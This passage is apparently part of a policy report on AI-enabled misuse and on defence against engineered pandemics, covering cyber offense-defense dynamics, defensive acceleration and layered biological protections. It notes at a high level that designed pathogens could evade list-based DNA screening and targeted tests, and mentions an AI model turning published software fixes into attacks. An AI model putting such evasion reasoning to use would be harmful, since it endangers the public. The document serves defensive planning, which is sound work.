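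Defenders in biology therefore have to start preparing from a forecast, well before anyone demonstrates the capability. In 2025, Toner thought the forecast for models that help novices make known pathogens was already clear enough to act on. By her reckoning, the time to prepare had begun more than a year and a half before December 2026.

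## Whether misuse and the response to it favour technologies of attack

Defenders who prepare based on a forecast have to choose which technologies to build, and some choices could help attackers. Earlier sections covered whether AI lets people carry out existing attacks with fewer resources. This section considers a separate claim, that misuse and the fear of it change what people develop. Frightened governments could build more tools for attack, which could give attackers a lasting advantage that nobody intended, or they could build better protection, in which case misuse could end up strengthening defence.

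Some responses to misuse in 2026 favoured defence and others favoured attack. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to repair software, and the White House tightened the rules on buying synthetic DNA. But Z.ai trained a model to find vulnerabilities and then released it to everyone. Four mechanisms might make the response favour attack, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

### Breaking into networks for protection

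A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself look threatening to another, whose response leaves both less safe. The problem is worse when nobody can tell protection from preparation for attack. In Defense One's *Writing the Rules of Cyberwar* (2017), the security researcher Ben Buchanan points out that neighbours have little reason to fear walls and towers, which cannot move, but good reason to fear tanks and bombers. Breaking into a foreign network is more like building tanks, even when the aim is protection.

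*The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (Buchanan, 2017) describes a case from documents leaked by Edward Snowden. Chinese hackers were stealing secrets from American networks, and the NSA's defenders asked the agency's own hackers for help. The NSA's hackers got into five computers the Chinese group was using and found lists of future targets and the code of new hacking tools. The NSA could then feed such information into automated systems that blocked attacks. In another case, its defenders foresaw and stopped a hacking attempt against four senior military leaders.

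These operations seem to have worked as defence, but they used the skills and access that an attack would need. Buchanan adds that a state planning a serious cyberattack usually has to enter the target's network long beforehand. A government that discovers an intruder therefore can't easily tell whether the intruder is spying, protecting itself or preparing to cause damage. In the 1990s, American officials feared that a set of intrusions by three teenagers was an Iraqi attempt to hinder a military deployment.

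These cases show that states break into networks for defensive reasons and that victims can badly misjudge an intruder, but not that a defensive intrusion led its victim to develop new means of attack. The nearest example began with a hostile act, Russia's interference in the 2016 US election. Afterwards, the Obama administration reportedly approved placing code in sensitive Russian systems that could later trigger a retaliatory attack. The operation was meant to deter Russia, but Russia could reasonably have seen it as preparation for an attack.

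Cost helps to explain why governments do this. *The cybersecurity dilemma in a nutshell*, a summary of Buchanan's argument, notes that protecting everything is prohibitively expensive when an attacker can strike anywhere, so intrusion can be the cheaper defence. AI could weaken this incentive by making it easier to secure one's own software, or strengthen it if the backlog of unrepaired flaws keeps growing. Buchanan also worries that the widespread belief that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace encourages states to strike first. If Slayton is right that this belief is poorly founded, exaggerated claims about AI could shift spending towards attack without any change in the real balance.

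The biological version is more speculative. A laboratory that studies dangerous pathogens to make vaccines has much of what a weapons programme would need, so a rival might suspect it of weapons work. Fear of misuse can also become a reason to compete. The Hoover Institution's *Biosecurity Really* (2025) argues that the United States needs to lead in biotechnology partly to dissuade others from using it to cause harm. A rival could see that ambition as a threat, though the argument is not evidence that any rival does.

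Rivalry does not always lead to recklessness either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy risky technologies before learning to make them safe, and finds that a state that is behind will often wait. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state does not use the risky technology unless it catches up.

### Keeping vulnerabilities secret

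A government agency that discovers a zero-day can report it to the software's maker or keep it for its own operations. Keeping it leaves everyone who uses the software exposed, including the country's own citizens.

The best-known examples of the danger are the WannaCry and NotPetya outbreaks of 2017. In June, Defense One reported that ransomware believed to use stolen NSA tools was spreading across the globe for the second time in two months. Microsoft had released a patch for the underlying flaw in March, so slow installation was partly to blame. But if the NSA had reported the flaw when it found it, users would have had longer to update and the stolen tool would have been less valuable.

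It is unclear whether AI will lead agencies to hoard more software flaws. Better search tools help an agency find more flaws that it could keep secret. Early access to new models could give US agencies a few weeks to search for flaws before anyone else, though no public evidence shows that they have kept flaws found this way.

A secret software flaw is worth less if other people with similar tools will soon find it. If the chance of somebody else finding a flaw is 1% each month, the chance that it stays secret for a year is 89%. If better tools raise the monthly chance to 10%, the chance of a year's secrecy falls to 28%. An agency that wants a reserve for a future conflict would then have less reason to hoard flaws, but one with an immediate use for a flaw might hurry to use it.

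### Research that also teaches attackers

Defensive research can give attackers knowledge, tools or trained people, as is well documented in software. The malware laboratory of June 2026 drew on published security research, and GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into attacks. Defenders also learn what to look for from published work, so these cases do not show that secrecy would have been better.

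In biology, the most troubling case is the 2001 anthrax letter attacks in the United States. The main suspect worked at an Army laboratory that developed defences against biological weapons. He died before a trial, and a later scientific review found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from. If he was responsible, defensive work had given him his skill and access. The government responded to the attacks by greatly expanding biodefence research, which also increased the number of people working with dangerous pathogens. This is a documented case of misuse changing what a country develops, but it does not show that the expansion did more harm than good.

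Gain-of-function research raises the same problem more directly. Scientists give a pathogen new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily, sometimes to learn what a natural outbreak might do. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, considers the risks of accident and misuse obvious in advance, because the method involves making the pathogen more dangerous. He suggests speeding up work on vaccines against the whole class of pathogens, which would be safer than creating a dangerous variant in order to prepare for it.

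### Protection that makes a weapon safer to use

A government that could protect its own population beforehand would have less reason to fear using a contagious pathogen. This is conjecture, since it rests on reasoning about motives and not on a known attack.

The closest historical parallel is nuclear missile defence. A country with good missile defences might be more willing to strike first, because it could hope to stop the enemy's remaining missiles. Such concerns contributed to the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences.

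Whether a protective measure favours attack depends on who has it. A secret vaccine for one army could let it use a biological weapon with less risk to its own soldiers, whereas clean air in public buildings everywhere would also protect the intended victims.

### Developing protection first

Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development as a way to influence which technologies come first. In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned the idea into a principle that research policy should delay technologies that increase a risk where possible, and advance those that reduce it. They distinguish three kinds of risk-reducing technology.

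| Kind | How it reduces risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety technology | Modifies the risky technology | Locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon |
| Defensive technology | Reduces the harm without changing how the risky technology basically works | Seat belts and airbags |
| Substitute technology | Gives similar benefits with less risk | Clean energy in place of fossil fuels |

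Sandberg favours speeding up protection because bans often fail. In his review of past attempts, no ban was fully effective, but bans tended to work when a technology needed large and visible facilities, few people wanted it, and one authority could decide on the ban and enforce it. They tended to fail when people could develop the technology cheaply in places that were hard to monitor. Tools for attacking software are clearly hard to ban, and some biological technologies may become so as laboratory work gets cheaper.

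A dangerous project is hard to stop when there are many independent funders, because it needs only one mistaken approval. If each of 20 funders has a 5% chance of wrongly approving it, the chance that at least one does so is 64%. Having many funders can also help a good project. If each of the 20 has an 80% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the chance that at least one accepts it is still almost 99%. Sandberg sees this as a reason to accelerate protective technology. But this approach works only if funders can recognise which projects are protective, since a harmful project that looks defensive also needs just one supporter.

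Solar power shows that deliberate support can change how fast a technology improves. The price of solar modules has fallen by about 20% each time the total number shipped has doubled. Ten doublings at that rate would cut the price by almost 90%. Protective equipment might get cheaper in a similar way if people bought enough of it, but vaccines and security software may not.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, popularised a related proposal called defensive acceleration, or "d/acc", in *My techno-optimism* (2023). Buterin wants faster technological progress in general, with most effort going into tools that protect people without concentrating power. He argues that free societies do better where defence is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland, and he expects conflict and eventually rule by the strongest where it is hard. He therefore offers defensive technology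 as an alternative to the kind of mass surveillance Bostrom described.

### What makes a technology defensive

In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) looks for tools that are "naturally more effective when used to build and to protect" than to destroy. Sandberg would also want them to act directly on the harm, spread easily and have effects that people can judge without much dispute. The four mechanisms suggest three further tests: whether a technology gives attackers something useful, whether a rival could mistake it for preparation to attack, and whether it protects people besides its owner.

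| Technology | Useful to an attacker? | Could alarm a rival? | Protects others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean indoor air | Hardly | No | Yes |
| A published software patch | Yes, until people install it | No | Yes |
| An AI system that finds vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes | If its users report and repair what they find |
| Breaking into hackers' computers | Yes, if someone steals the tools | Yes | If the intruder shares what it learns |
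| A secret vaccine held by one army | Yes, if that army is the attacker | Yes, if discovered | No |

AI systems are hard to classify as offensive or defensive because their effect depends on how people release and use them. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) argue in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* that most advanced systems are not inherently either, and that one system can favour attack in one field and defence in another. They think the outcome depends partly on who can use a system, how easily people can modify it and how its developer releases it. Whether a tool that finds vulnerabilities helps defence may therefore depend on whether its developer restricts access.

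Selective access is a problem for Buterin, who wants protection that does not depend on "the good guys" being in charge, because it requires a company or government to decide who the good guys are. Cleaner air protects people without that decision, but finding software flaws still requires it, and both kinds of protection seem necessary.

Experts can also misjudge a technology. In the 1960s, the Soviet scientist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that did not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep his work secret, and American engineers later used it in designing the stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks people can judge a technology more reliably when its danger comes from its defining feature, or when the technology improves gradually. Buterin accepts that some technologies will be hard to classify, but thinks many cases are clear enough to act on.

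### Whether the right incentives exist

Even if everyone agreed which technologies were defensive, somebody would have to build them. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, noted that Buterin did not explain what would change market incentives. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* similarly objects that the proposal relies on a culture in which builders choose protective technologies and admire others who do, even though incentives often shape culture. Buterin's 2025 essay partly answers this by suggesting that the owners of equipment should be liable if an AI system takes it over and uses it to cause catastrophic harm, which would give them a reason to secure it.

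In *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, Moulange calls for a more specific strategy for biological defence. This seems right, because a general preference for protection doesn't determine which product to develop or who should deploy it.

The criticism Buterin found most compelling is that there may not be enough time. If very powerful AI is only a few years away, speeding up good technologies may not be enough, and governments may also have to slow down dangerous ones. Buterin would start with legal liability and, if that were not enough, would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Most of this argument concerns AI that escapes human control, but it also applies to misuse, since pandemic defences take much longer to build than recent adaptation windows have lasted. However, Sandbrink and colleagues warn,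 in a passage quoted by *Thinking Out Loud*, that slowing a technology may be difficult unless a few coordinated actors lead its development.

### One rivalry has two balances

Critics of defensive acceleration also object that strengthening one defence can make the world more dangerous. A thought experiment with three countries illustrates their point. Countryland must spend $3 on attack for every $1 its neighbour Nationplace spends on defence, a balance of 3:1 that favours the defender. But Nationplace can attack Countryland for $1 for every $6 that Countryland spends on defence, a balance of 1:6. Multiplying the two gives what scholars call the compound balance:

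3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2, or 1:2

A result below 1 means that the rivalry favours attack when both directions are taken together. Countryland may find it cheaper to attack than to defend, even though its own attack is expensive.

The critics are wrong to infer from a compound balance of one half that both countries have reason to prefer attack. The compound balance is the product of the two countries' ratios of attack cost to defence cost, so a balance of one half guarantees only that attack is cheaper than defence for at least one of them. For example, the balance would be one half if attack cost ten times as much as defence for Nationplace and a twentieth as much as defence for Countryland.

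Now suppose that Countryland fortifies its borders. When Nationplace attacks, the balance improves for Countryland from 1:6 to 1:1, and the compound balance becomes 3:1 in favour of defence. But a third country, Stateground, secretly holds a contagious biological weapon, which it has not used because the disease would spread back to its own people. Countryland's sealed border removes that deterrent, and the compound balance between Countryland and Stateground becomes, say, 1:50.

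A systemic balance is meant to summarise all the rivalries in a group of states. One option is to take the geometric mean, which here is the square root of 3 × 1/50, or roughly 1:4. The new wall has made one rivalry safer and the system as a whole more prone to attack. But the result depends heavily on the choice of average. If the biological rivalry counted for nine times as much as the other because it could kill more people, the balance would be about 1:30.

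The example shows that a defensive technology can have this effect, but not that it often does. The example depends on a secret weapon, an attacker held back only by fear of infection, and a border tight enough to contain an epidemic. Still, it is a good reason to ask which opponents a new defence will affect, and to pursue alliances, inspections and treaties alongside that defence.

The objection is much weaker for lone attackers. A government defending against an unknown person has no second balance to consider, because it can't invade that person's country instead of protecting itself. It can arrest suspects, but arrests don't make a rival state feel threatened and arm itself in return. Better protection would also do little to reduce the fears of a lone attacker who is already willing to die. Organised groups fall somewhere in between, since they may fear that a disease could kill their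 supporters. Protection that reached everyone would reduce that fear, but it would also make the attack less effective.

### When a stronger offence leaves states better off

Defensive acceleration assumes that a shift towards defence is an improvement. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, find that this is not always true between states. In their model, two identical states decide how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. The attacker's chance of winning is

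m · a / (m · a + d)

where a is the attacker's arms, d is the defender's and m measures the advantage of offence. With equal arms, the attacker wins half the time if m is 1, and nine times in ten if m is 9.

In the model, states are best off when defence is very strong, worst off when neither side has much advantage, and somewhat better off than that when offence is very strong. Three effects produce this U-shaped pattern in welfare.

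- While peace lasts, a stronger offence forces both states to spend more on deterrence.
- Once offence is strong enough to make war unavoidable, extra arms matter less than who attacks. If m is 1 and both sides start with equal arms, 10% more arms raises the attacker's chance of winning by 2.4 percentage points. If m is 9, the gain is only 0.8 points, so states spend less.
- A stronger offence also makes wars shorter and more decisive, which reduces their cost.

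The winner then rules both territories and no longer needs to arm against the loser. Bressler and colleagues see something similar in Japan, where new armies and siege cannon helped end more than a century of civil war around 1600 and a long peace followed. They do not recommend conquest, since strong defence is still the best outcome in their model and voluntary union is better than war. The result also fails if war is too destructive, as it probably would be between nuclear powers. They also leave out some dangers of concentrated power.

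The right-hand side of the U depends on one victory ending the rivalry, so it is a poor guide to mass-casualty terrorism. Releasing a pathogen does not put the attacker in power, and catching the attacker does not stop others from trying. A more effective weapon can reduce the harm done by a war if it brings a quick conquest, but in a terrorist attack it may simply kill more people.

The closest equivalent to unification would be an authority able to stop every attacker in the world. That resembles the preventive policing and global governance that Bostrom considered, and the concentration of power that Buterin wants defensive technology to make unnecessary.

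## Protection against engineered pandemics

No authority can stop every attacker, so protection against an engineered pandemic has to include measures that work after someone has released a pathogen. Protective measures delay attackers' access to what they need, detect an outbreak early, block transmission between people, or treat and immunise those at risk. Four strategies published since 2022 cover most of these measures, but they group them differently and disagree about what to build first.

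In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), Esvelt expects thousands of people to become able to start a pandemic alone, and asks how to hold them back while governments build better defences. *The four pillars* (2025), by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who ran biosecurity grants at the funder Open Philanthropy, is a plan in case prevention fails. *Biosecurity Strategy* (2026), by Scharfman and Strahle, surveys the field for BlueDot Impact, which trains and funds people to work in it. *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues at Harvard, is a much longer plan for the US government.

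| Effect on an outbreak | Esvelt | Four pillars | BlueDot | Harvard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay access | "Delay" | Outside the plan | "Delay" | Prevention |
| Detect early | "Detect" | Third pillar | "Detect" | Detection, plus tracing the source |
| Block transmission | "Defend", his main emphasis | First two pillars: protective equipment and safe buildings | "Withstand" | Protective equipment, as one part of the response |
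| Treat and immunise | Worth having but unreliable | Fourth pillar | "Combat" | Readiness and response, a main emphasis |

Esvelt, Snyder-Beattie and the Harvard group all want genetic monitoring that can detect an unfamiliar pathogen, as well as supplies and plans prepared in advance. They differ most over vaccines and physical protection. Esvelt argues that the only reliable defence against the worst pathogens is to prevent infection, and Snyder-Beattie likewise starts with respirators. In its main recommendations, the Harvard group mentions protective equipment once, in a list with tests, drugs and vaccines, and does not mention air cleaning.

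Much of this difference comes from the threats each plan addresses. The Harvard plan also covers natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents, which will probably involve relatives of known viruses, so preparing vaccines for those families makes sense. Snyder-Beattie plans for a pathogen that is not on anyone's list. According to an interview by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, his team thinks its plan could at least halve the worst biological risks, though no one has a way to test that judgement.

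Scharfman and Strahle add two supporting layers, policy and recruiting skilled people. They believe that suitable measures already exist and that the main shortage is teams to develop and deploy them.

### Delaying access

Laboratories usually order DNA from companies that make it to a specified sequence. The company can compare each order with sequences from known dangerous pathogens, have a specialist review any match, and confirm who the customer is. It needs to check the customer because vaccine researchers order such sequences too.

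Esvelt estimates that secure screening of all DNA orders could cut unauthorised access more than a hundredfold. He also estimates that perhaps 30,000 people have doctorates and the relevant laboratory skills, so a hundredfold cut would leave about 300 with access. But screening is far from universal. In a test that Amodei cites, 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order they should have questioned.

The White House policy of November 2026 makes a voluntary practice a condition of federal research funding, in stages over 340 days. Specialists quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of an article in *Science*, welcome the policy but point to large gaps. It does not apply to buyers without federal money or to sales outside the United States. It covers new desktop DNA machines but not those already in laboratories, which manufacturers may offer to buy back but are not required to. The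 standards agency NIST must oversee the policy without a matching budget. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University adds that some ways to alter a pathogen do not require synthetic DNA from a supplier.

Legislation could close the first gap, and a draft already exists, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are pursuing their own efforts. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty because foreign suppliers want to sell in the United States.

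*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) proposes as goals for 2030 that more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers, and that 90% correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those did it well, 72% would catch a dangerous order. That would stop most buyers who chose a supplier at random, but a buyer who knew which suppliers to use could avoid the checks. A third goal is therefore to keep buyers uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through.

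Most screening checks sequences for resemblance to listed pathogens, so it may miss a sufficiently unfamiliar design. The Harvard group wants the law to require screening by function, in which software predicts what a sequence would do. Functional screening would be harder to evade, but it depends on good predictions about biology nobody has seen before, and the tools are still in development.

Adding newly discovered threats to a public list also helps attackers, who can learn from it what is dangerous. Esvelt proposes that scientists instead report them privately to the people who maintain a screening database. The database would mix the real sequences with plausible decoys, so that suppliers could block an order without anyone learning which entries are real threats. He also wants to end funding for research that tries to identify viruses able to cause pandemics, and to have a treaty against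 it modelled on nuclear test bans. Many virologists would object that such research helps them prepare for natural outbreaks. Esvelt answers that most of the animal viruses in question will never infect people, so publishing a list of them would help attackers more than it would help doctors.

### Detecting an outbreak early

Health agencies usually learn of an outbreak after people get sick. In the United States, software flags unusual patterns in records from hospital emergency departments. This worked badly for COVID-19, which arrived during the influenza season and looked like influenza. The systems registered more respiratory illness, but Sherwood-Randall and colleagues note that nobody could distinguish the increase from the normal winter rise. A pathogen that spreads for weeks before causing symptoms would be even harder to notice.

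Sewage gives an earlier signal, because infected people shed genetic material whether or not they see a doctor. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers found the virus in wastewater four to seven days before the corresponding rise in cases. If infections double every three days, responding that much earlier means facing 2.5 to 5 times fewer infections. The US wastewater network covers about 47% of the population. It relies mainly on targeted tests, which are sensitive and cheap but detect only the genetic sequences of pathogens chosen in advance. BioWatch, the American network of air sensors, has the same limitation, and its results take 12 to 36 hours.

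Untargeted, or metagenomic, sequencing avoids this problem by reading fragments of all the genetic material in a sample. Most of that material comes from harmless microbes, food and people, so software compares samples over time and looks for fragments that keep becoming more common, or that appear in several cities in the same pattern. Esvelt argues that anything able to cause a pandemic must carry genetic material and must multiply, so analysts can spot the growth before they know what the organism does. He would start with wastewater from airports and arriving aircraft, where a new disease is likely to appear early.

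Untargeted sequencing is less sensitive than a targeted test and costs considerably more, because a new pathogen may make up only a tiny share of the material sequenced. Pilot programmes exist, but the Harvard group found no system that gives the United States continuous, real-time warning. Samples from patients can help because they contain far more of the pathogen than samples of a city's sewage. Sequencing in ordinary hospitals, which the group also recommends, could identify an unusual infection from a handful of cases.

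Snyder-Beattie sets the demanding target of recognising any new pathogen at least a month before it has infected most people. If infections double every three days, they double ten times in a month and grow about a thousandfold, so detection has to come by the time about 0.1% of people, or 8 million worldwide, have caught the disease. That would be far too late to contain it by tracing contacts. The main use of detection at that stage would be to give everyone else a month to put on respirators and stay at home.

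A warning also has to lead to action. The United States and South Korea both found their first COVID-19 case on 20 January 2020. South Korea's emergency rules let private laboratories and hospitals start testing quickly, and the country reported about 20,000 tests a day by mid-February. American laboratories had the same technology, but regulations initially kept them from using their own tests on patients, and the only authorised test had a manufacturing fault. Better sensors would not have removed the resulting delay in testing. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues conclude that agencies should settle who decides what, and practise it, before the next outbreak.

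### Respirators for essential workers

A respirator's protection factor is the concentration of particles outside it divided by the concentration inside. A factor of 100 means that about 1% of particles get through, according to *The four pillars*.

| Equipment | Protection factor | Particles that get through | Price of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | Below 10 | More than 10% | 5–10 cents |
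| Disposable N95 | 10–100 | 1–10% | $0.50–1 |
| Reusable rubber half-mask | 100–1,000 or more | 1% or less | $20–80 |
| Powered respirator, with a fan that blows filtered air | About 10,000 | 0.01% | $600–2,500 |
| Sealed suit with its own air supply | About 1 million | 0.0001% | $2,000–10,000 |

Snyder-Beattie prefers the elastomeric respirator, a reusable half-mask. A worker can use one for six months without changing the filters, and it lasts more than ten years in storage. Governments could therefore buy these respirators long before an emergency, which they can't do with a vaccine against an unknown disease.

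The first people to protect are those who must leave home to keep food, water, electricity, policing and health care going. Esvelt estimates that there are roughly 35 million of them in the US, slightly more than 10% of the population. The studies behind *The four pillars* give a range of 12 to 45 million. If these workers fell ill or refused to come in, people who stayed safely at home would still lose water and food. Snyder-Beattie aims for most of the world's critical workers to have a respirator within 24 hours of an alarm, which requires local stockpiles.

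Whether a factor of 100 is enough depends on the dose. Esvelt calculates, very roughly, that someone sharing a small room with a measles patient might be exposed to as many as 10,000 infectious units of virus. A half-mask with a factor of 100 would let through 100 units, quite possibly enough to infect. If the patient also wore one, the combined factor would be 10,000 and the other person would inhale about one unit. This works only if the patient's mask filters exhaled air, and many existing models release it through an unfiltered valve.

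Esvelt would prefer powered respirators, redesigned to be comfortable enough for a whole shift and to leave the face visible. They protect the wearer regardless of what other people do, and a poor fit matters less. But nobody yet makes a cheap version that meets his requirements, so half-masks seem the better purchase for now, with powered respirators for people who work close to patients.

Respirators protect only the people who wear them. Esvelt wants a design that works even when an untrained person wears it badly, so his plan depends mainly on workers being willing to put it on. *The four pillars* assumes that people will also wear the equipment properly. Snyder-Beattie expects them to if infection means almost certain death. That is plausible, but much less so for a disease that kills one person in a hundred, or one whose symptoms take years to appear. Even a frightened worker has to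 remove the mask to eat and sleep, and can be infected then if the air is unsafe or the outside of the mask is contaminated.

Readiness to supply protective equipment in a pandemic is poor. A 2024 study quoted by Longterm Wiki found that manufacturers could not produce enough high-quality respirators for a future pandemic. American policy already calls for enough protective equipment to meet peak demand among health and other essential workers, and *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*, from the Federation of American Scientists, argues for buying it in advance.

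### Cleaner air and ultraviolet light

People have to decide to wear a respirator every day, but clean indoor air protects them even if they have never heard of the outbreak. Ventilation replaces indoor air with outdoor air, and filters remove particles from the air already inside. If the air mixes well, the level of airborne virus is roughly inversely proportional to the rate of cleaning, so raising the rate from two room volumes an hour to six would cut the level to about a third. The rate in aircraft cabins is more than 20. Filters and fans are available now and well understood, but Esvelt notes that reaching aircraft levels in ordinary buildings would be expensive and often noisy.

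Ultraviolet light can kill microbes without moving the air. Conventional germicidal lamps can harm skin and eyes, so installers point them at the upper part of a room. Far-ultraviolet light, with wavelengths of about 200 to 230 nanometres, seems much safer because the dead outer layer of the skin and the tear film over the eye absorb it before it reaches living cells. It can still penetrate microbes because they are far smaller than human cells.

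By Esvelt's figures, a dose of 1 to 2 millijoules per square centimetre kills about 90% of exposed pathogens. The higher of two safety limits he quoted in 2022, for skin, allowed 478 millijoules per square centimetre a day, or about 1 millijoule a minute over an eight-hour shift. At that strength, the lamps would kill 90% of the airborne microbes in a room every minute or two. But a breath takes about a second to pass between two people in conversation, and in that time the light would kill only 2% to 4% of the microbes in it. Killing 90% within a second or two would take a lamp 60 times as strong. Esvelt suggests lamps that brighten only when somebody speaks or coughs, but the lamps available in 2022 couldn't do this, and suitable light-emitting diodes would have had to be at least 50 times more efficient to compete.

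The more conservative of the two limits was 23 millijoules, about a twentieth as high. Far-ultraviolet light can also produce ozone, which is harmful to breathe. A larger uncertainty is whether lamps that kill microbes in a test chamber prevent infections among people who also meet in corridors, on buses and at home. A five-year research programme announced in March 2025 plans a randomised trial in about 50 real settings, according to Longterm Wiki. Governments can install filters now, but until such a trial succeeds, far-ultraviolet light remains a promising technology that they should test quickly.

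*The four pillars* also considers what people could do within two weeks of an alarm. Factories already make large amounts of triethylene glycol, whose vapour seems to kill airborne microbes and to be safe to breathe, though both points need more study. Households might also make rough air filters from insulation and a furnace fan. Snyder-Beattie calls this idea speculative and wants researchers to test whether randomly chosen people could follow the instructions.

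### Why layers multiply

None of these measures has to be perfect, since an outbreak shrinks once each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. That average is the reproduction number, R. If several independent measures each block a share of infections, the new reproduction number is

R × (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × …

where e₁ is the share that the first measure blocks, e₂ the share that the second blocks, and so on. The table starts with 100 infected people and an R of 3, and adds measures that each halve transmission.

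| Measures in force | Reproduction number | New infections in the tenth round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5.9 million |
| One | 1.5 | 5,800 |
| Two | 0.75 | 6 |
| Three | 0.375 | Fewer than 1 |

Two equally strong measures together end the outbreak, while either alone only slows it. A trial of just one might therefore give a disappointing result.

The two measures will not stop the outbreak if too few people comply. Suppose each measure halves transmission only when everyone uses it, and its effect falls in proportion to use. With 60% compliance, each measure blocks 30% of infections, R falls only to 1.47, and the outbreak grows. Compliance with both has to reach about 85% to bring R below 1. Even with average compliance that high, the disease can go on spreading at nearly its original rate among people who refuse protection if they mostly meet one another.

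A less obvious problem is that protective measures can overlap. Suppose half of all infections happen at home and half in shared buildings. Perfect air cleaning in shared buildings would lower R from 3 to 1.5, and so would perfect respirators worn only in those buildings. Using both would still leave R at 1.5, because they prevent the same infections. Lowering it further would require measures that reduce infections at home, such as testing people so they know when to isolate from their families, or giving the sick somewhere else to stay.

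When measures partly overlap, the result falls between 0.75 and 1.5. Planners should therefore ask where each measure prevents infections as well as how many it prevents. For this disease, a modestly effective measure at home would help more than a second highly effective one in offices.

Testing can be one of these layers. Esvelt thinks that daily tests for everyone could control most pandemic pathogens if the tests detected infections before people became most contagious and infected people then isolated. Contact tracing works less well against fast-spreading diseases, since someone with influenza often infects others about two and a half days after catching it. He therefore suggests a phone system that warns people when the disease reaches a friend of a friend of a friend, so that those most at risk can put on a respirator before they meet an infected person.

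### Vaccines and the 100-day goal

Scientists can design a messenger RNA vaccine within a day of sequencing a virus's genome. The vaccine carries instructions for the body's cells to make a harmless piece of the virus, which the immune system learns to recognize. Most of the delay comes from testing, approval, manufacture and delivery. The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 countries support, aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of scientists sequencing a new pandemic virus. The first COVID-19 vaccines took about eleven months.

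It might still be too slow. Scientists in South Africa sequenced the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus on 11 November 2021. Within 100 days, Esvelt notes, it had infected a quarter of the United States and as much as half of Europe. A pathogen that an attacker released in several places at once could spread faster.

The earlier layers determine whether a 100-day vaccine is useful. In Snyder-Beattie's example, the outbreak is detected ten doublings before most people are infected. At three days per doubling, the vaccine would arrive about 70 days too late. If respirators, clean air and isolation stretched the doubling time to ten days, ten doublings would take 100 days and the first doses would arrive just in time to protect some people. Pushing R below 1 would remove the deadline, because the outbreak would shrink.

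Defenders can also do more of the work on vaccines in advance. The Harvard group recommends developing prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics, so that researchers only have to adapt a product they already understand. It also wants major hospitals to keep clinical trial teams and contracts ready, and the government to reserve manufacturing capacity from private companies. America's rapid vaccine programme in 2020 depended heavily on military contracts and logistics, which might be unavailable if an attack came during a war. Esvelt suggests combining the first two stages of clinical trials and giving the vaccine to contacts of known cases, which could slow the outbreak while showing whether the vaccine works.

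These preparations would greatly improve the response to most natural outbreaks. But scientists still have no HIV vaccine after four decades of work, so no plan can guarantee a vaccine for every pathogen. Vaccines and antiviral drugs that work on whole families of viruses would help, but Esvelt warns that a capable attacker could design a pathogen to resist any publicly known treatment.

### What a designed pathogen could evade

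An attacker can study existing defences before designing a pathogen. Pathogen-agnostic defences, which work without advance knowledge of which pathogen is spreading, are therefore more valuable against a designed pathogen than against a natural one.

| Measure | What it depends on | Could a designed pathogen evade it? |
|---|---|---|
| Screening against a list | Resemblance to known threats | Yes, in principle |
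| Screening by function | Correct prediction of what a sequence does | Harder, but predictions can be wrong |
| Targeted tests | A genetic sequence chosen beforehand | Yes, until scientists update the test |
| Untargeted sequencing | Genetic material that becomes more common | Very hard for anything that spreads widely |
| Existing vaccines and drugs | Features of known pathogens | Yes |
| A new vaccine | Features of the actual pathogen | Harder, but it arrives late |
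| Respirators and filters | The physical behaviour of particles | Very hard |
| Far-ultraviolet light | Damage to the microbe itself | Hard, though some microbes need a larger dose |

The measures that hold up best rely on the fact that a pathogen must enter the body and multiply to cause a pandemic. Snyder-Beattie focuses on the lungs because people can't stop breathing, and because rich countries already control water and food fairly well.

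Snyder-Beattie gives another reason for optimism about detection. He expects AI that can redesign pathogens to be at least as good at recognising them, since checking a result is usually easier than producing it. The argument is doubtful for screening DNA orders, which requires predicting what an unfamiliar sequence would do in a human body. It is more convincing for sewage monitoring, where analysts can see whether something is spreading without having to predict its effects.

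Physical defences also have weaknesses. An attacker might exploit people's habits, since respirators protect people only while they are wearing them. Snyder-Beattie's worst case is an organism that persists in soil and dust and infects people from there. Covering the mouths of the sick would then do little, and isolation at home would protect only those whose homes had filtered air. He is less confident that a protection factor of 100 would be enough in that case.

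Scharfman and Strahle add that AI can help attackers faster than anyone can build physical defences, because factories and ventilation systems can't be improved as quickly as software. But a respirator bought in 2027 will not become obsolete when a better AI model comes out, whereas a list of dangerous sequences might become outdated. *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats* describes how US agencies have nevertheless put most of their effort into developing a separate drug or vaccine for each disease.

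### Whether resilience deters attackers

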